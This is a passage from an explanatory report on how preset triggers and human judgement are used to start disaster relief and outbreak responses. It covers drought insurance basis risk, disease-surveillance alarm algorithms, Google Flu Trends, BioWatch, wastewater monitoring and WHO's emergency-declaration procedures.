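In Type I basis risk, the forecast is sound but the less likely outcome happens. If an agency acts whenever the chance of drought is 75 per cent, no drought will follow a quarter of its actions, even if the forecasts are accurate. In Type II, the probabilities are wrong. Drought might follow only half of those 75 per cent forecasts, because the model is faulty or the climate has changed.

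It takes a long record to tell unreliable forecasts from bad luck. Even if an agency's forecasts correctly give a 75 per cent chance of disaster each time, at least two of its first four activations will be false alarms about one time in four. An agency that changes its trigger after every false alarm may be correcting an error that doesn't exist, and it loses the consistent record it needs to find real ones.

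Basis risk affects funders and recipients differently. Suppose drought hits ten villages, and a fund pays nine of them plus one village that had plenty of rain. The fund has spent what it expected to, but the tenth drought-hit village has lost its harvest and received nothing. Thompson and Gibbins argue that insurers can spread Type I risk over many contracts and worry mainly about Type II, while for communities every miss matters.

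During its 2016 drought, Malawi had insurance with African Risk Capacity, an African Union scheme that pays when a model estimates enough damage. The model didn't trigger a payment at first, partly because it used unsuitable information about what farmers had planted. The scheme paid only after a review, months into the food crisis. Local staff who knew which crops were in the fields could have caught the mistake beforehand.

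Mexico had a different problem with a catastrophe bond, which pays a government when a disaster meets precise conditions. The bond paid nothing after Hurricane Odile in 2014 and only part of the possible sum after Hurricane Patricia in 2015. The conditions depended on air pressure at the centre of the storm, and a hurricane chaser's unofficial readings strongly influenced the official pressure estimates for both storms. Even if nobody cheated, an insurer or a government could send its own observer into a future storm and report the reading only if it helped.

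Thompson and Gibbins recommend using official measurements where possible and paying for enough instruments to establish whether the trigger was met. They also suggest payments that rise gradually. If a bond pays $100 million below a certain pressure and nothing above it, a tiny measurement error can change the payment by $100 million. If the payment rises in ten equal steps, the same error changes it by at most $10 million.

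More complicated triggers can reduce basis risk, but people may not understand them. One practitioner told Thompson and Gibbins about choosing a less accurate scheme because the countries involved didn't understand the modelled losses used in the alternative. Some governments assume they will receive money after any major disaster, and they lose trust in the scheme when it doesn't come.

### Do early payments help?

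In Madagascar, an evaluation by FAO and government partners compared households that received early aid with a control group. Among the households that received aid, 78 per cent planted crops, against 60 per cent in the control group, and 38 per cent bought and used fertiliser, against 12 per cent. They also scored 7 points, or about 34 per cent, lower on a measure of harmful coping, such as skipping meals.

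The effect on diets was smaller. The food consumption score rose by 3 points, or about 12 per cent, which implies an average of around 25 without the aid and 28 with it. Both averages are in the standard scale's "borderline" band, between poor and acceptable. About 77 per cent of households said the help came in time, so for nearly a quarter it may have come too late, even though the trigger was reached months before the lean season. PreventionWeb doesn't explain how the evaluators chose the control group, so some of the difference may have existed before the aid arrived.

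Results from Bangladesh support the same conclusion. In July 2020 the World Food Programme sent about $53 to each of some 23,000 households when forecasts showed severe flooding on the Jamuna river. The economist Ashley Pople and colleagues compared recipients with similar households that got nothing, and found that recipients were 36 per cent less likely to go a day without eating during the flood. The households weren't assigned at random, though the researchers tried to make the groups comparable.

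These evaluations mostly show that poor families do better with cash than without it, and they provide little evidence about the trigger. To measure the value of acting early, researchers have to give the same amount to similar households, some before a shock and others after it. They would also need to compare an automatic rule with a committee using the same forecasts to measure the rule's value. Neither the Madagascar nor the Bangladesh comparison included such a committee, so the choice between rules and judgement still rests mainly on case histories and reasoning about incentives.

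### Combining rules with judgement

Automatic triggers have the greatest advantage over judgement where delay is harmful and the people who decide have reasons to wait, as in Somalia. Triggers also make it possible to buy insurance, because an insurer can estimate how often a numerical threshold will be crossed but not how often a committee will vote to pay. The Start Network later set up a separate fund with fixed triggers, which let it buy reinsurance in case many disasters at once used up the money.

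Committees can deal with events that nobody modelled. The Start Network's original fund has paid out ahead of a disease outbreak in Madagascar and a surge of migrants in Costa Rica, neither of which a rainfall trigger would have caught. This flexibility is a good argument for discretion in any field without much history, including AI companies' advance commitments. But committees are slower and less consistent than preset triggers, and they are open to the usual biases of group decisions.

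A human override can keep much of the speed of a fixed trigger if the action goes ahead when nobody decides. If a committee must approve each payment, an absent member or a long argument can block the money. The same delay would not block a payment that goes out unless the committee stops it within, say, 48 hours. Madagascar uses the first arrangement, since its working group has to confirm an activation. Nuclear plants are closer to the second, because passing a threshold creates a duty to declare an emergency and the director's discretion is mainly to declare sooner.

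Agencies can also make the later steps reversible, as the Red Cross does with its second forecast check in Hanoi. One practitioner told Thompson and Gibbins that a way to stop would have helped in a slow-moving event. Such a scheme needs separate levels for starting and stopping, as the Russian River closures do. Thompson and Gibbins think the need for simplicity will probably outweigh the benefits of such refinements in new schemes.

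Overrides could also provide the missing comparison between rules and judgement. If an agency recorded what its trigger required, what its staff did instead and what happened next, it would learn, after enough cases, whether the trigger or the staff had been right more often. Staff would have to write down their reasons before they knew how the season turned out.

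## How early do disease surveillance systems detect outbreaks?

Health agencies have much more data for testing their triggers than volcano observatories or drought funds do. Doctors and laboratories report cases every week, and outbreaks of common diseases return often enough for an agency to learn whether its alarms were right. But the reports take time to arrive, and a small rise in cases may be due to chance. Agencies have tried to detect outbreaks earlier by using better statistics and signs that appear before laboratory results.

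### Computing an alarm from routine counts

Suppose a district averages 10 cases of a disease a week, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 3. The simplest alarm goes off when one week's count exceeds 19, which is three standard deviations above the average. It catches a sudden jump but can miss a slow rise, because it treats each week separately.

A *cumulative-sum chart*, or CUSUM, carries any excess forward to the next week:

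new sum = old sum + this week's count − average − allowance

If the result is negative, the sum resets to zero, so a run of quiet weeks can't delay the alarm for a later outbreak. The allowance keeps small random excesses from building up. Statisticians usually set it at half the rise they want to detect. In this example, the allowance is 2, and the alarm sounds when the sum exceeds 12.

| Week | Cases | Cases minus 12 | Sum |
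|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −3 | 0 |
| 2 | 11 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 13 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 12 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 14 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 15 | 3 | 6 |
| 7 | 16 | 4 | 10 |
| 8 | 17 | 5 | 15 |

The chart gives an alarm in week 8, although no single week came close to 20 cases. One isolated week with 20 cases would set off the simple alarm but not the chart's, because it would add only 8 to the sum and the limit is 12. Lowering the limit to 8 would bring the chart's alarm forward to week 7 but cause more false alarms.

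A CUSUM needs a normal average, which many places don't have. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) developed the Early Aberration Reporting System (EARS), which needs only a short history. *FluBreaks*, a study of flu detection, describes weekly versions of the three EARS methods. C1 compares the latest count with the average and standard deviation of the four weeks just before it. A growing outbreak soon raises that baseline, which partly masks the rise, so C2 leaves a one-week gap between the baseline and the latest count. In the table, week 8 is 1.6 standard deviations above the C1 baseline but 2.7 above the C2 baseline. C3 combines the C2 scores of recent weeks, so several moderately high counts can together set off an alarm.

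These short baselines don't account for the time of year, so an ordinary winter rise can look like an outbreak. In 1996, the statistician Paddy Farrington and colleagues published a method that uses several years of records instead. It fits a regression to the counts from the same few weeks of each earlier year, including any long-term trend. Weeks with past outbreaks get less weight because they would otherwise make a new outbreak look normal. The regression gives an expected count for the current week and an upper limit that the count should rarely exceed by chance. A count above that limit triggers an alarm. The method doesn't work for a new disease because there are no counts from earlier years to compare.

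To compare detection algorithms fairly, researchers have to hold the false alarm rate constant. *Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks of Ross River virus* did this for seven algorithms and a mosquito-borne disease in Western Australia. One of its two settings was a false alarm rate of 0.005. On daily data, that means about two false alarms a year, or about 180 for an agency that watches 100 combinations of disease and place. The algorithms did not differ significantly in speed when the researchers counted only the outbreaks that each one caught, a measure that can make an algorithm look fast because it catches only the obvious outbreaks. They did differ when a missed outbreak counted as taking its whole duration to detect.

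In *A Simulation-Based Study on the Comparison of Statistical and Time Series Forecasting*, C3 did best among the EARS methods in almost all the simulated outbreaks. Real outbreaks may differ in shape from simulated ones, so an agency would still need to test C3 on its own records.

### Counting symptoms instead of diagnoses

Detection algorithms cannot make up for the time it takes a case to reach the agency. *Syndromic surveillance* shortens this delay by counting symptoms, such as fever with a cough, without waiting for a laboratory test. New York City's system covers more than 95 per cent of emergency department visits and has a delay of about one day, according to *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013). The CDC's national network of doctors has a delay of one to two weeks.

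Symptoms can also appear in health records before positive tests do. *Long-term wastewater surveillance of SARS-CoV-2* (Liabeuf, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 health indicators for the Montpellier area of France. Visits for suspected COVID-19 generally rose before positive tests, which rose before hospital admissions and deaths.

Syndromic data can be misleading because many illnesses cause the same symptoms and frightened people visit hospitals more often. In April 2009, health workers had already identified a new influenza virus in an outbreak in Queens, New York, when visits for flu-like symptoms jumped across much of the country. Syndromic data helped measure that wave but did not provide the first warning.

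### Fixed thresholds for meningitis

Many health services can't run a regression every week. In the African meningitis belt, which stretches from Senegal to Ethiopia, health centres report suspected cases weekly and district staff compare the total with fixed thresholds. The World Health Organization (WHO) has recommended the following thresholds since 2014, shown here for a district of 100,000 people.

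| Threshold | Suspected cases in a week | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 3 | Inform the authorities, investigate, send samples to a laboratory, prepare for an epidemic |
| Epidemic | 10 | Vaccinate the district if a vaccine covers the strain; distribute treatment |

The lower threshold requires a reassessment, and the higher one, the epidemic threshold, requires action. *Definition and characterization of localised meningitis epidemics in Burkina Faso* explains that the designers of the epidemic threshold wanted it to predict epidemics in which 0.1 per cent of the population falls ill within a year. In this district that is 100 people, so officials start vaccinating when 10 fall ill in a single week.

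Case rates are misleading in small populations, because one case in a town of 10,000 is a rate of 10 per 100,000. The epidemic threshold for populations under 30,000 is therefore five cases in a week or a doubling of cases over three weeks.

Vaccination should begin within four weeks of an outbreak crossing the epidemic threshold, but it often begins later. In Nigeria in 2017, three states took nine weeks on average, according to *Time delays in the response to the Neisseria meningitidis serogroup C outbreak*. Earlier campaigns took two to five weeks in Sudan, six in Chad and four to nine in Burundi. The same study cites one estimate that, with each week of delay, vaccination fails to prevent 3 to 8 per cent of the cases it could have prevented, and another that vaccinating within four weeks protects about three times as many people as vaccinating within six. These estimates are hard to reconcile,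 so the effect of a week's delay is uncertain, but nine weeks is too long by either estimate.

Burkina Faso's 2019 meningitis vaccination campaigns show that the trigger itself can be quick enough. *Expansion of Neisseria meningitidis Serogroup C Clonal Complex 10217 during Meningitis Outbreak* reports that vaccination began 6 days after one area crossed the threshold and 26 days after a second did. In a third area it took 67 days, because parts of the area were remote and dangerous to reach. A lower threshold would have started that campaign earlier, but the access problems would have remained.

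Thresholds designed for one kind of outbreak can miss another. Pneumococcus, a different bacterium, also causes meningitis in the region. *Evaluation of pneumococcal meningitis clusters in Burkina Faso* found 20 clusters in which a district had at least five such cases in a week. A threshold of 10 suspected cases per 100,000 would have caught 2 of them, a threshold of 5 would have caught 6, and a threshold of 3 would have caught 10. None of the 20 met WHO's provisional definition of a pneumococcal outbreak, partly because it required more than 10 confirmed cases in one week. Most clusters were also short, so vaccine might have arrived too late even if every cluster had been detected immediately.

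### Google Flu Trends

In November 2008 Google began estimating flu from web searches, which it could count within a day. Its engineers took the 50 million most common search queries in the United States and tested how closely each tracked the CDC's figures for flu-like illness between 2003 and 2007. Google Flu Trends used the 45 best queries. With so many candidates and only a few winters of data, some queries were bound to match by luck. High school basketball, for example, is also played in winter, so the engineers removed searches about it by hand.

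The estimates explained 91 per cent of the weekly variation in the national figures during the years used to build the model. Olson and colleagues found that the estimates explained 64 per cent afterwards. For New York, the share fell from 89 to 3 per cent.

Most of that drop came from the 2009 influenza pandemic, which began in spring, outside the usual season. Google's model detected about 3 per cent of the extra flu-like illness that doctors recorded nationally in the first wave. Its estimates stayed below the level expected without an epidemic, while New York City had its largest flu epidemic of the decade.

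Correlation, a common measure of accuracy, concealed this failure because it does not measure differences in size. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), by a team from Google and the CDC, used correlation among its measures and concluded that the original model had performed well. Google's figures rose and fell in the same weeks as the CDC's, so the two series were closely correlated even during the missed wave. A river gauge that recorded every 10-foot rise as 4 inches would correlate perfectly with the river's level, but its readings would be too low to trigger a flood warning.

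Google rebuilt the model in September 2009 with data from the pandemic. It tracked the national autumn wave well, but in the winter of 2012–13 it estimated 2.7 times as much extra illness as doctors recorded. It also put the start of the season eight weeks too early and the peak three weeks too late.

Changes in how people searched probably caused much of this error. News coverage of a harsh flu season leads healthy people to look up symptoms. Google also began suggesting related searches in 2011, and in early 2012 it began showing possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms such as "fever" and "cough". Both changes could increase flu searches without anyone falling ill. News coverage can't be the whole explanation, because the estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. Google never published its list of queries, so outsiders can't work out how much each cause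 contributed.

Google revised the model twice more and closed the service in 2015. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, think it deserves a better reputation. They point out that the CDC's first figures are incomplete and change as late reports arrive, so a fair comparison should include those errors. Even so, excluding 2012–13, Google's average squared error was about 2.5 times that of the CDC's first figures. They then corrected each Google estimate using the previous three weeks of Google and CDC figures. This reduced the error by 44 per cent overall and by 80 per cent in 2012–13, and made the estimates more accurate than the CDC's first figures. The searches contained useful early information, but the model needed weekly adjustment and Google was revising it at intervals of a year or more.

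### BioWatch

The US government started BioWatch in 2003 to detect a biological attack before anyone fell ill. Machines in more than 30 cities draw air through filters. Staff take the filters to laboratories, which test them for DNA from a short list of dangerous microbes. A result takes 12 to 36 hours. The programme cost nearly $87 million in 2015.

The U.S. bioterrorism detection program produced 149 false positives between 2003 and 2014, or about one a month, according to MPR News' *U.S. bioterrorism detection program is unreliable, report finds* (2015). Most involved the bacterium that causes tularemia, or rabbit fever. Los Angeles Times' *U.S. system to detect bioterrorism can’t be counted on, government watchdog finds* (2015) quotes scientists as saying that harmless relatives of the bacterium had apparently triggered the test. After one alarm in 2005, officials considered closing the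 National Mall in Washington. They decided to disregard that result and others, sometimes after hours of discussion.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which runs BioWatch, said these were not false positives, because the laboratories had found the DNA they were looking for. A committee of the National Academies replied that they were false positives for practical purposes, since no attack had taken place. A mayor deciding whether to close a city centre needs the committee's definition, because that decision depends on whether there has been an attack, not just on whether the laboratory test was accurate.

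Biological attacks are so rare that even a good detector would give mostly false alarms. The greater problem is that nobody knows whether BioWatch would detect an attack. Officials told GAO, Congress's audit office, that the system could detect an attack large enough to cause 10,000 casualties, but they had never specified how sensitive the equipment must be to do so (*DHS Should Not Pursue BioWatch Upgrades or Enhancements*, 2015). Because they can't release live anthrax in a city to test the system, they relied on tests in sealed chambers and on harmless substitutes, which may behave differently in city air.

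Google Flu Trends became less accurate as people changed how they searched, whereas BioWatch gave false alarms because it detected DNA from natural microbes that was in the air before the system launched. Testing each city's air for this DNA beforehand might have prevented many of the false alarms.

### How much warning does sewage give?

People infected with SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, often shed it in their faeces, whether or not they feel ill or take a test. Cities therefore began testing sewage in 2020, hoping to detect each wave of infections before patients arrived at clinics.

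Recent studies disagree about how much time wastewater testing gains. *When Testing Went Quiet, the Sewers Kept Talking* (Javanmardi, Neusser and colleagues, 2026) analyses five years of samples from Munich. *Temporal Alignment of Wastewater Signals with Clinical Indicators of Respiratory Illness Postpandemic* (Bi, Sandoval and colleagues, 2026) examines ten Texas counties, and *Correlations between Wastewater Concentrations of Influenza A and Respiratory Syncytial Viruses* (Burnor, Rane and colleagues, 2026) examines 18 sewage systems in California. *Long-Term Sewage Survey of SARS-CoV-2, Influenza A and Respiratory Syncytial Virus (RSV)* (2025) covers a city of one million. RSV is a common infection most dangerous to infants and old people.

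| Place | Compared with | SARS-CoV-2 | Influenza | RSV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montpellier | Hospital admissions | 8–12 days ahead during the pandemic | | |
| Munich | Reported cases | No consistent lead | | |
| Texas | Emergency visits | Usually 3–15 days ahead | Often simultaneous | Usually behind, by up to 2 weeks |
| California | Laboratory tests | | No consistent lead | Behind |
| City of one million | Diagnoses | 5 days ahead | 9–10 days ahead | No lead |

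The studies disagree partly because they make different comparisons. Patients reach hospital days after infection, so sewage data has a longer lead over admissions than over positive tests. The Munich researchers compared weekly figures, which can easily hide a lead of a few days.

Sewage testing also gives less advance warning when clinics find cases sooner. In Ottawa and Hamilton, Canada, sewage signals came 5 to 10 days ahead of new diagnoses before mass vaccination, according to *The Crucial Role of Laboratory Medicine*. Afterwards they no longer came ahead of diagnoses, but they still came three or four days ahead of hospital admissions.

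Nappies may explain why RSV rises later in sewage than in clinical tests. Young children tend to catch the virus early in the season, and the virus they shed goes into the rubbish instead of the sewer. In two Californian counties, positive tests in children under five came one to three weeks before the rise in RSV in sewage. Only one county had enough adult cases to check, and neither adult cases nor virus levels in sewage clearly rose first there. These findings fit the explanation, but they come from only two hospitals.

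Even a real lead may not give officials any extra time. Researchers usually calculate the lead afterwards, by sliding one curve along the other until they match best. Bi and colleagues filled the gaps between samples with a smooth curve that depends partly on later samples, which would not have been available at the time. Liabeuf and colleagues also caution that their result is not a forecast. If a city samples once a week, an average of three and a half days passes between a rise and the next sample. Two days in the laboratory bring the delay to five and a half days, which cancels a five-day lead unless clinical reports are also slow.

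Some claims of early warning are too generous. *Wastewater-Based Surveillance of SARS-CoV-2 and Modeling of COVID-19 Infection Trends* (2025) reports up to 17 days of warning, but its own analysis found that the link between sewage measurements and infections was strongest on the same day. The link remained statistically detectable for up to 17 days, which is not a lead time.

Sewage monitoring has been more clearly useful where testing has stopped. In Munich, the amount of virus in sewage per reported case stayed near its usual level while testing was mandatory and rose markedly after the requirement ended in March 2023. The ratio fell each winter, when more sick people saw a doctor, and rose again in spring. This suggests that a larger share of infections was going unreported, not that each infected person was shedding more virus.

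### Why proxies decay

Searches, sewage and reported cases are *proxies*, indicators that stand in for something harder to measure. To estimate infections from a proxy, analysts divide the signal by the amount they expect each infection to produce. If the actual amount per infection changes, the estimate will be wrong even when every measurement is accurate.

The relationship between a signal and the number of infections can change because people behave differently, as with web searches and testing, or because the virus changes. Liabeuf and colleagues cite a model in which people with the Omicron variant shed 50 to 60 per cent less virus into sewage than people with earlier variants. An analyst who still used the earlier shedding rate would estimate 4,000 to 5,000 infections when there were 10,000. New sources of virus can also add to the signal. After March 2024, waste from dairies handling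 milk from cows with bird flu probably raised influenza readings in some Californian sewage, so Burnor and colleagues ended their study before then.

Correlation is a poor check for this kind of decay, as it was for Google. *Wastewater as an early indicator for short-term forecasting COVID-19 hospitalization in Germany* (2025) reports a correlation above 0.8 between virus levels in sewage and hospital admissions, even though the relationship changed over time.

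Regular recalibration works better, but it requires a second measurement that is slower and more reliable. Suppose people normally make three flu searches for every visit to a doctor, and a new search feature raises this to six. Estimates that still assume three will be double the true number. When the official counts arrive two weeks later, analysts can calculate the new ratio and use it from then on. They can also run a CUSUM on the proxy's errors, so that a series of small overestimates sets off an alarm about the indicator itself. An agency that closes its old surveillance system to save money can no longer do either, because it loses the official counts.

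Recalibration helps much less with an unfamiliar event. Google's first model was fitted only to data from ordinary winters, so no adjustment before April 2009 could have accounted for how people search in a spring pandemic. Even the rebuilt model, fitted with data from that wave, reproduced only 28 per cent of the wave's extra illness in New York City. BioWatch's operators have no record of past attacks to calibrate against.

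## How do health authorities decide that an outbreak is an international emergency?

Statistical alarms can show a health ministry that cases are rising, but other countries may not learn of the danger unless the ministry reports it. The International Health Regulations, a treaty that binds nearly every country, specify when a government must report. Officials first use a short checklist to decide whether to notify WHO. WHO's Director-General then decides whether to declare a *public health emergency of international concern*, which until recently was the highest international alarm.

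### The checklist in Annex 2

The 1969 regulations covered only three diseases. They did not require China to report SARS (severe acute respiratory syndrome), a new and often fatal lung infection that began spreading in the south of the country in late 2002. *Global Public Health Security* explains that the 2005 regulations extended the duty to report to any event that might become an international emergency, so governments needed a way to recognise such events. They use WHO's *Decision Instrument for the Assessment and Notification of Events*, a one-page flowchart in Annex 2 of the regulations. In the 2005 version, officials first sort the event into one of three groups.

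| Event | What officials must do |
|---|---|
| A single case of smallpox, SARS, polio from the wild virus, or human influenza of a new subtype | Notify WHO |
| Cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever, West Nile fever, Ebola and similar fevers, or a disease of special regional concern, such as dengue | Answer the four questions |
| Anything else that might be of international concern, including events with an unknown cause | Answer the four questions |

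The four questions are:

- Is the event doing serious harm to people's health?
- Is it unusual, or did it come as a surprise?
- Is there a real danger that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a real danger that other countries will restrict travel or trade because of it?

If at least two answers are yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. Otherwise the flowchart ends with the words "Not notified at this stage. Reassess when more information becomes available."

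Suppose five people in a remote town die of a fever that doctors can't identify. Officials agree that this is unusual, but they don't yet know whether the illness is a serious threat or could spread abroad. They can answer yes to only one question, so they don't have to notify WHO. A week later, a nurse who treated the patients dies, and a trader from the town falls ill across the border. The officials can now also answer yes to the questions about seriousness and international spread, so they must notify WHO.

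The case depends on somebody reassessing the event after that first week, but Annex 2 does little to ensure this, since it doesn't specify who must do it, by what date, or what counts as new information. The 24-hour limit also starts at the assessment rather than at the first suspicious death, so a health ministry can take three weeks over its assessment and still notify WHO on time. By comparison, staff at a US nuclear plant have 15 minutes from the moment the readings reach them.

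Under amendments agreed in 2024, a government that lacks the information to complete the checklist "should" keep WHO informed, whereas the older text only allowed it to. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) reproduces the amendments with each change marked.

### How well the checklist works

Haustein and colleagues (2011) asked the national offices that deal with WHO to apply the checklist to ten fictitious events, and compared their decisions with those of an expert panel. The offices identified about 80 per cent of the events that the panel considered notifiable, but correctly excluded only about 50 per cent of the others. They also agreed with one another more about the notifiable events than about the others. These percentages are very rough because they are based on five notifiable events and four that were not. The exercise also didn't include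 the political pressure to delay that officials may face in a real outbreak.

A larger test, published in 2012, used 175 real events from a catalogue of emerging diseases. One investigator answered the four questions for each event, using only information available at the time. Three experts who had not seen those answers then judged in hindsight whether each event had been of international concern.

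| | Of international concern | Not of international concern |
|---|---|---|
| **Checklist requires notification** | 44 | 80 |
| **Checklist does not** | 2 | 49 |

The checklist is much better at ruling events out than at confirming that they are of international concern. Its *sensitivity*, or hit rate, was 96 per cent. Its *specificity*, the share of events not of international concern that it correctly left out, was 38 per cent, so its false-positive rate was 62 per cent. A positive result therefore has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.5 and raises the chance that an event is of international concern from 26 to 35 per cent. A negative result lowers that chance to 4 per cent.

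Most of the errors came from vague wording. The investigator and the experts agreed about seriousness in 50 per cent of events, unusualness in 58 per cent, international spread in 81 per cent, and travel or trade restrictions in 96 per cent. The last figure may be high simply because restrictions are rare, so "no" is usually the right answer.

Low specificity does little harm while notifications are few, because a notification only starts a discussion with WHO. *Assessment of Public Health Events through International Health Regulations, United States, 2007–2011* reports that by December 2011, WHO had posted 24 events reported by the United States on its secure website, half of them connected with influenza. That is about five a year from a large country with good laboratories, so WHO staff had time to look at many that proved unimportant.

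Despite its size, the 2012 test shows only how well an official can predict the eventual answers to the checklist, because the experts judged each event by the same four criteria at a later date. It doesn't show whether notifying WHO would have changed the course of any outbreak.

In *Descriptive review and evaluation of the functioning of the International Health Regulations*, Anema, Druyts and colleagues (2012) surveyed 133 national offices, and 77 per cent said they always or usually used the checklist. Half wanted numerical thresholds for particular diseases. Such thresholds would help with cholera, for which countries have decades of records, but not with previously unseen diseases, which are the main reason the checklist exists.

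### From notification to declaration

An international emergency is legally defined as an extraordinary event that endangers other countries through the spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. The WHO Director-General consults the government concerned and takes advice from an emergency committee, a group of outside experts convened for that event. The government can argue against a declaration but can't veto it, because the procedure continues if the two sides don't agree within 48 hours.

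A declaration leads to temporary recommendations, which governments may ignore. The recommendations expire after three months unless the Director-General extends them. The expiry makes them a better trigger for reassessment than the last line of Annex 2, because someone has to review the evidence again by a known date.

The word "extraordinary", like "serious" and "unusual", has no numerical threshold. *How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) examines all 101 statements that emergency committees issued between April 2009 and November 2023. The statements cover ten events, seven of which WHO declared emergencies. The paper finds that committees applied the criteria inconsistently and often didn't explain how an event met them.

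During the 2018 to 2020 Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the World Health Organization's emergency committee advised against a declaration at its first three meetings, even though it called the outbreak extraordinary and acknowledged that cases had reached Uganda. It thought that formal recommendations would not improve the response. A month after the third meeting it changed its mind, citing a first case in Goma, a city of two million, and a lack of world attention, which is not one of the criteria for a declaration.

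Committee statements have become longer and better argued since COVID-19. They are still public documents written with governments in mind, so they may leave out the reasons that persuaded members in private. Whatever the reason, the threshold for declaring an emergency changes from one event to the next, so no one can calculate a useful hit rate for these declarations.

### Influenza, Ebola and COVID-19

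WHO declared its first international emergency on 25 April 2009, over a new H1N1 influenza virus. At the time, it also used a separate six-phase pandemic scale based on how far a virus had spread, regardless of how severe the illness was. Phase 4 meant sustained transmission between people, and Phase 6 meant spread through communities in at least two of WHO's regions.

WHO moved to Phase 6 on 11 June 2009. Most patients had a mild illness, but many governments had planned for a much deadlier virus, and some had tied vaccine orders to the phases. Critics accused WHO of exaggerating the danger. The phase was accurate, since the virus had spread around the world. The mistake was to tie expensive actions to a threshold that did not measure the losses they would prevent, so governments could not apply the cost-loss rule. WHO has since abandoned the scale.

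Ebola in West Africa exposed a different fault, the lack of any rule obliging WHO's Director-General to convene an emergency committee when the disease crossed a border. Laboratories confirmed the outbreak in Guinea in March 2014, and Liberia reported cases before the end of that month. WHO did not declare an emergency until 8 August, when more than 900 people had died. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000. The committee gave international spread as one of its reasons, but Ebola had first crossed a border more than four months earlier. A simple trigger, such as "convene the committee when two countries have confirmed cases", would have brought the experts together in the spring, although they might still have advised waiting.

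The committee met quickly over COVID-19, on 22 and 23 January 2020, but its members split almost evenly on whether to advise declaring an emergency. They knew that the virus was passing between people, but nearly all the cases were in China. They could only advise for or against a declaration, and they asked WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert. Over the following week, confirmed cases in China rose from fewer than 600 to more than 7,000, and WHO declared an emergency on 30 January.

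That week probably mattered less than what governments did afterwards. Many took strong measures only in March, when WHO started to call COVID-19 a pandemic. The word had more effect than the formal alarm, even though it had no legal meaning at the time because the regulations didn't define it.

### The pandemic emergency

In January 2020 the committee had asked for a lower step on the ladder, but in June 2024 governments added a higher one. The World Health Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies* (2024) defines a *pandemic emergency* as an international emergency, caused by a communicable disease, that meets four conditions:

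- It has spread widely to and within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It is exceeding what health systems there can cope with, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It requires rapid, equitable and enhanced international action that involves the whole of government and society.

The words "at high risk" allow the Director-General to declare a pandemic emergency before the damage occurs. Unlike the 2009 phases, the definition also takes account of severity, by including the strain on health systems. But it contains no numbers, so a committee could disagree about "high risk" as easily as earlier committees disagreed about "extraordinary". The Assembly asked the Director-General to develop a risk assessment method for both levels.

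Declaring the new level triggers few additional duties, because the amended articles on temporary recommendations and on access to vaccines and medicines apply to every international emergency, pandemic or not. Its effect therefore depends mainly on whether governments take the label more seriously. The amendments came into force for most countries on 19 September 2025, but not for the United States, which had rejected them.

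Another Ebola epidemic was the first outbreak to test the new arrangement. On 15 May 2026, a laboratory in Kinshasa confirmed that Bundibugyo virus, a species of Ebola virus with no approved vaccine or treatment, was causing deaths in the north-east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an international emergency two days later. At WHO's media briefing on 20 May, he said he was the first Director-General to declare one before convening a committee.

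The known outbreak was still small, with eight confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) gives reasons to think it was much larger. Eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive. Two travellers with no apparent link to each other had also fallen ill in Kampala, the Ugandan capital, within a day of each other. This would be unlikely if only a few people in the Congo were infected.

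Tedros decided that the outbreak was not a pandemic emergency, and the committee agreed with him on both points on 19 May. WHO rated the risk as high in the region but low for the world. In August, WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) described the epidemic's rapid growth as of grave concern, but the classification stayed the same. The Director-General extended the international emergency again on 18 November. By 24 November the Congo had reported over 12,000 cases and 5,900 deaths, according to Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026). WHO has not yet declared a pandemic emergency for any disease.

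The declaration came two days after laboratory confirmation in 2026, compared with more than four months in 2014, so WHO had largely corrected the delay in declaring. The epidemic still became very large. A prompt declaration can't make up for late detection or for places that responders can't reach. Tedros acknowledged that the virus had been circulating for some time before anyone detected it, and GeneXpert, an automated testing system, can't detect this species. Fighting in the area has since kept health workers away from patients.

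Some critics regard any declaration as late. WHO declared emergencies over mpox in 2022 and again in August 2024. Els Torreele wrote a report on mpox for the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, published in October 2026. In *Declaring A Health Emergency Is A ‘Signal Of Failure’*, Cullinan (2026) quotes Torreele as saying that there were many warning signs by 2023. Cases were increasing and a new variant was spreading through sexual contact, but little happened until the second declaration. The famine declaration in Somalia also released help only after the harm was widespread.

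The mpox case supports the intermediate alert level that the COVID-19 committee wanted. The evidence in 2023 might have justified sending vaccines and investigators to the Congo even if it did not justify declaring an international emergency. But governments could ignore an intermediate level as easily as many ignored the COVID-19 emergency declaration during February 2020, so it would be useful only if it released money or required someone to act.

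### Why governments hesitate to report

A government may lose money by reporting an outbreak. Other countries may stop flights, refuse its exports or warn tourists away, even if the outbreak turns out to be small. In the survey by Anema and colleagues, 18 per cent of national offices worried that telling WHO early would lead to unnecessary travel or trade restrictions, and 22 per cent had the same worry about telling their neighbours. More of them, 28 per cent, worried that contacting WHO early would attract needless media attention. About 42 per cent had none of the listed concerns about contacting WHO.

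These figures probably understate the problem, because WHO commissioned the survey and the people who answered it were not the ministers who have to explain lost exports. Forty per cent of the offices needed clearance from two or three people or offices before notifying, which gives a reluctant minister a chance to delay.

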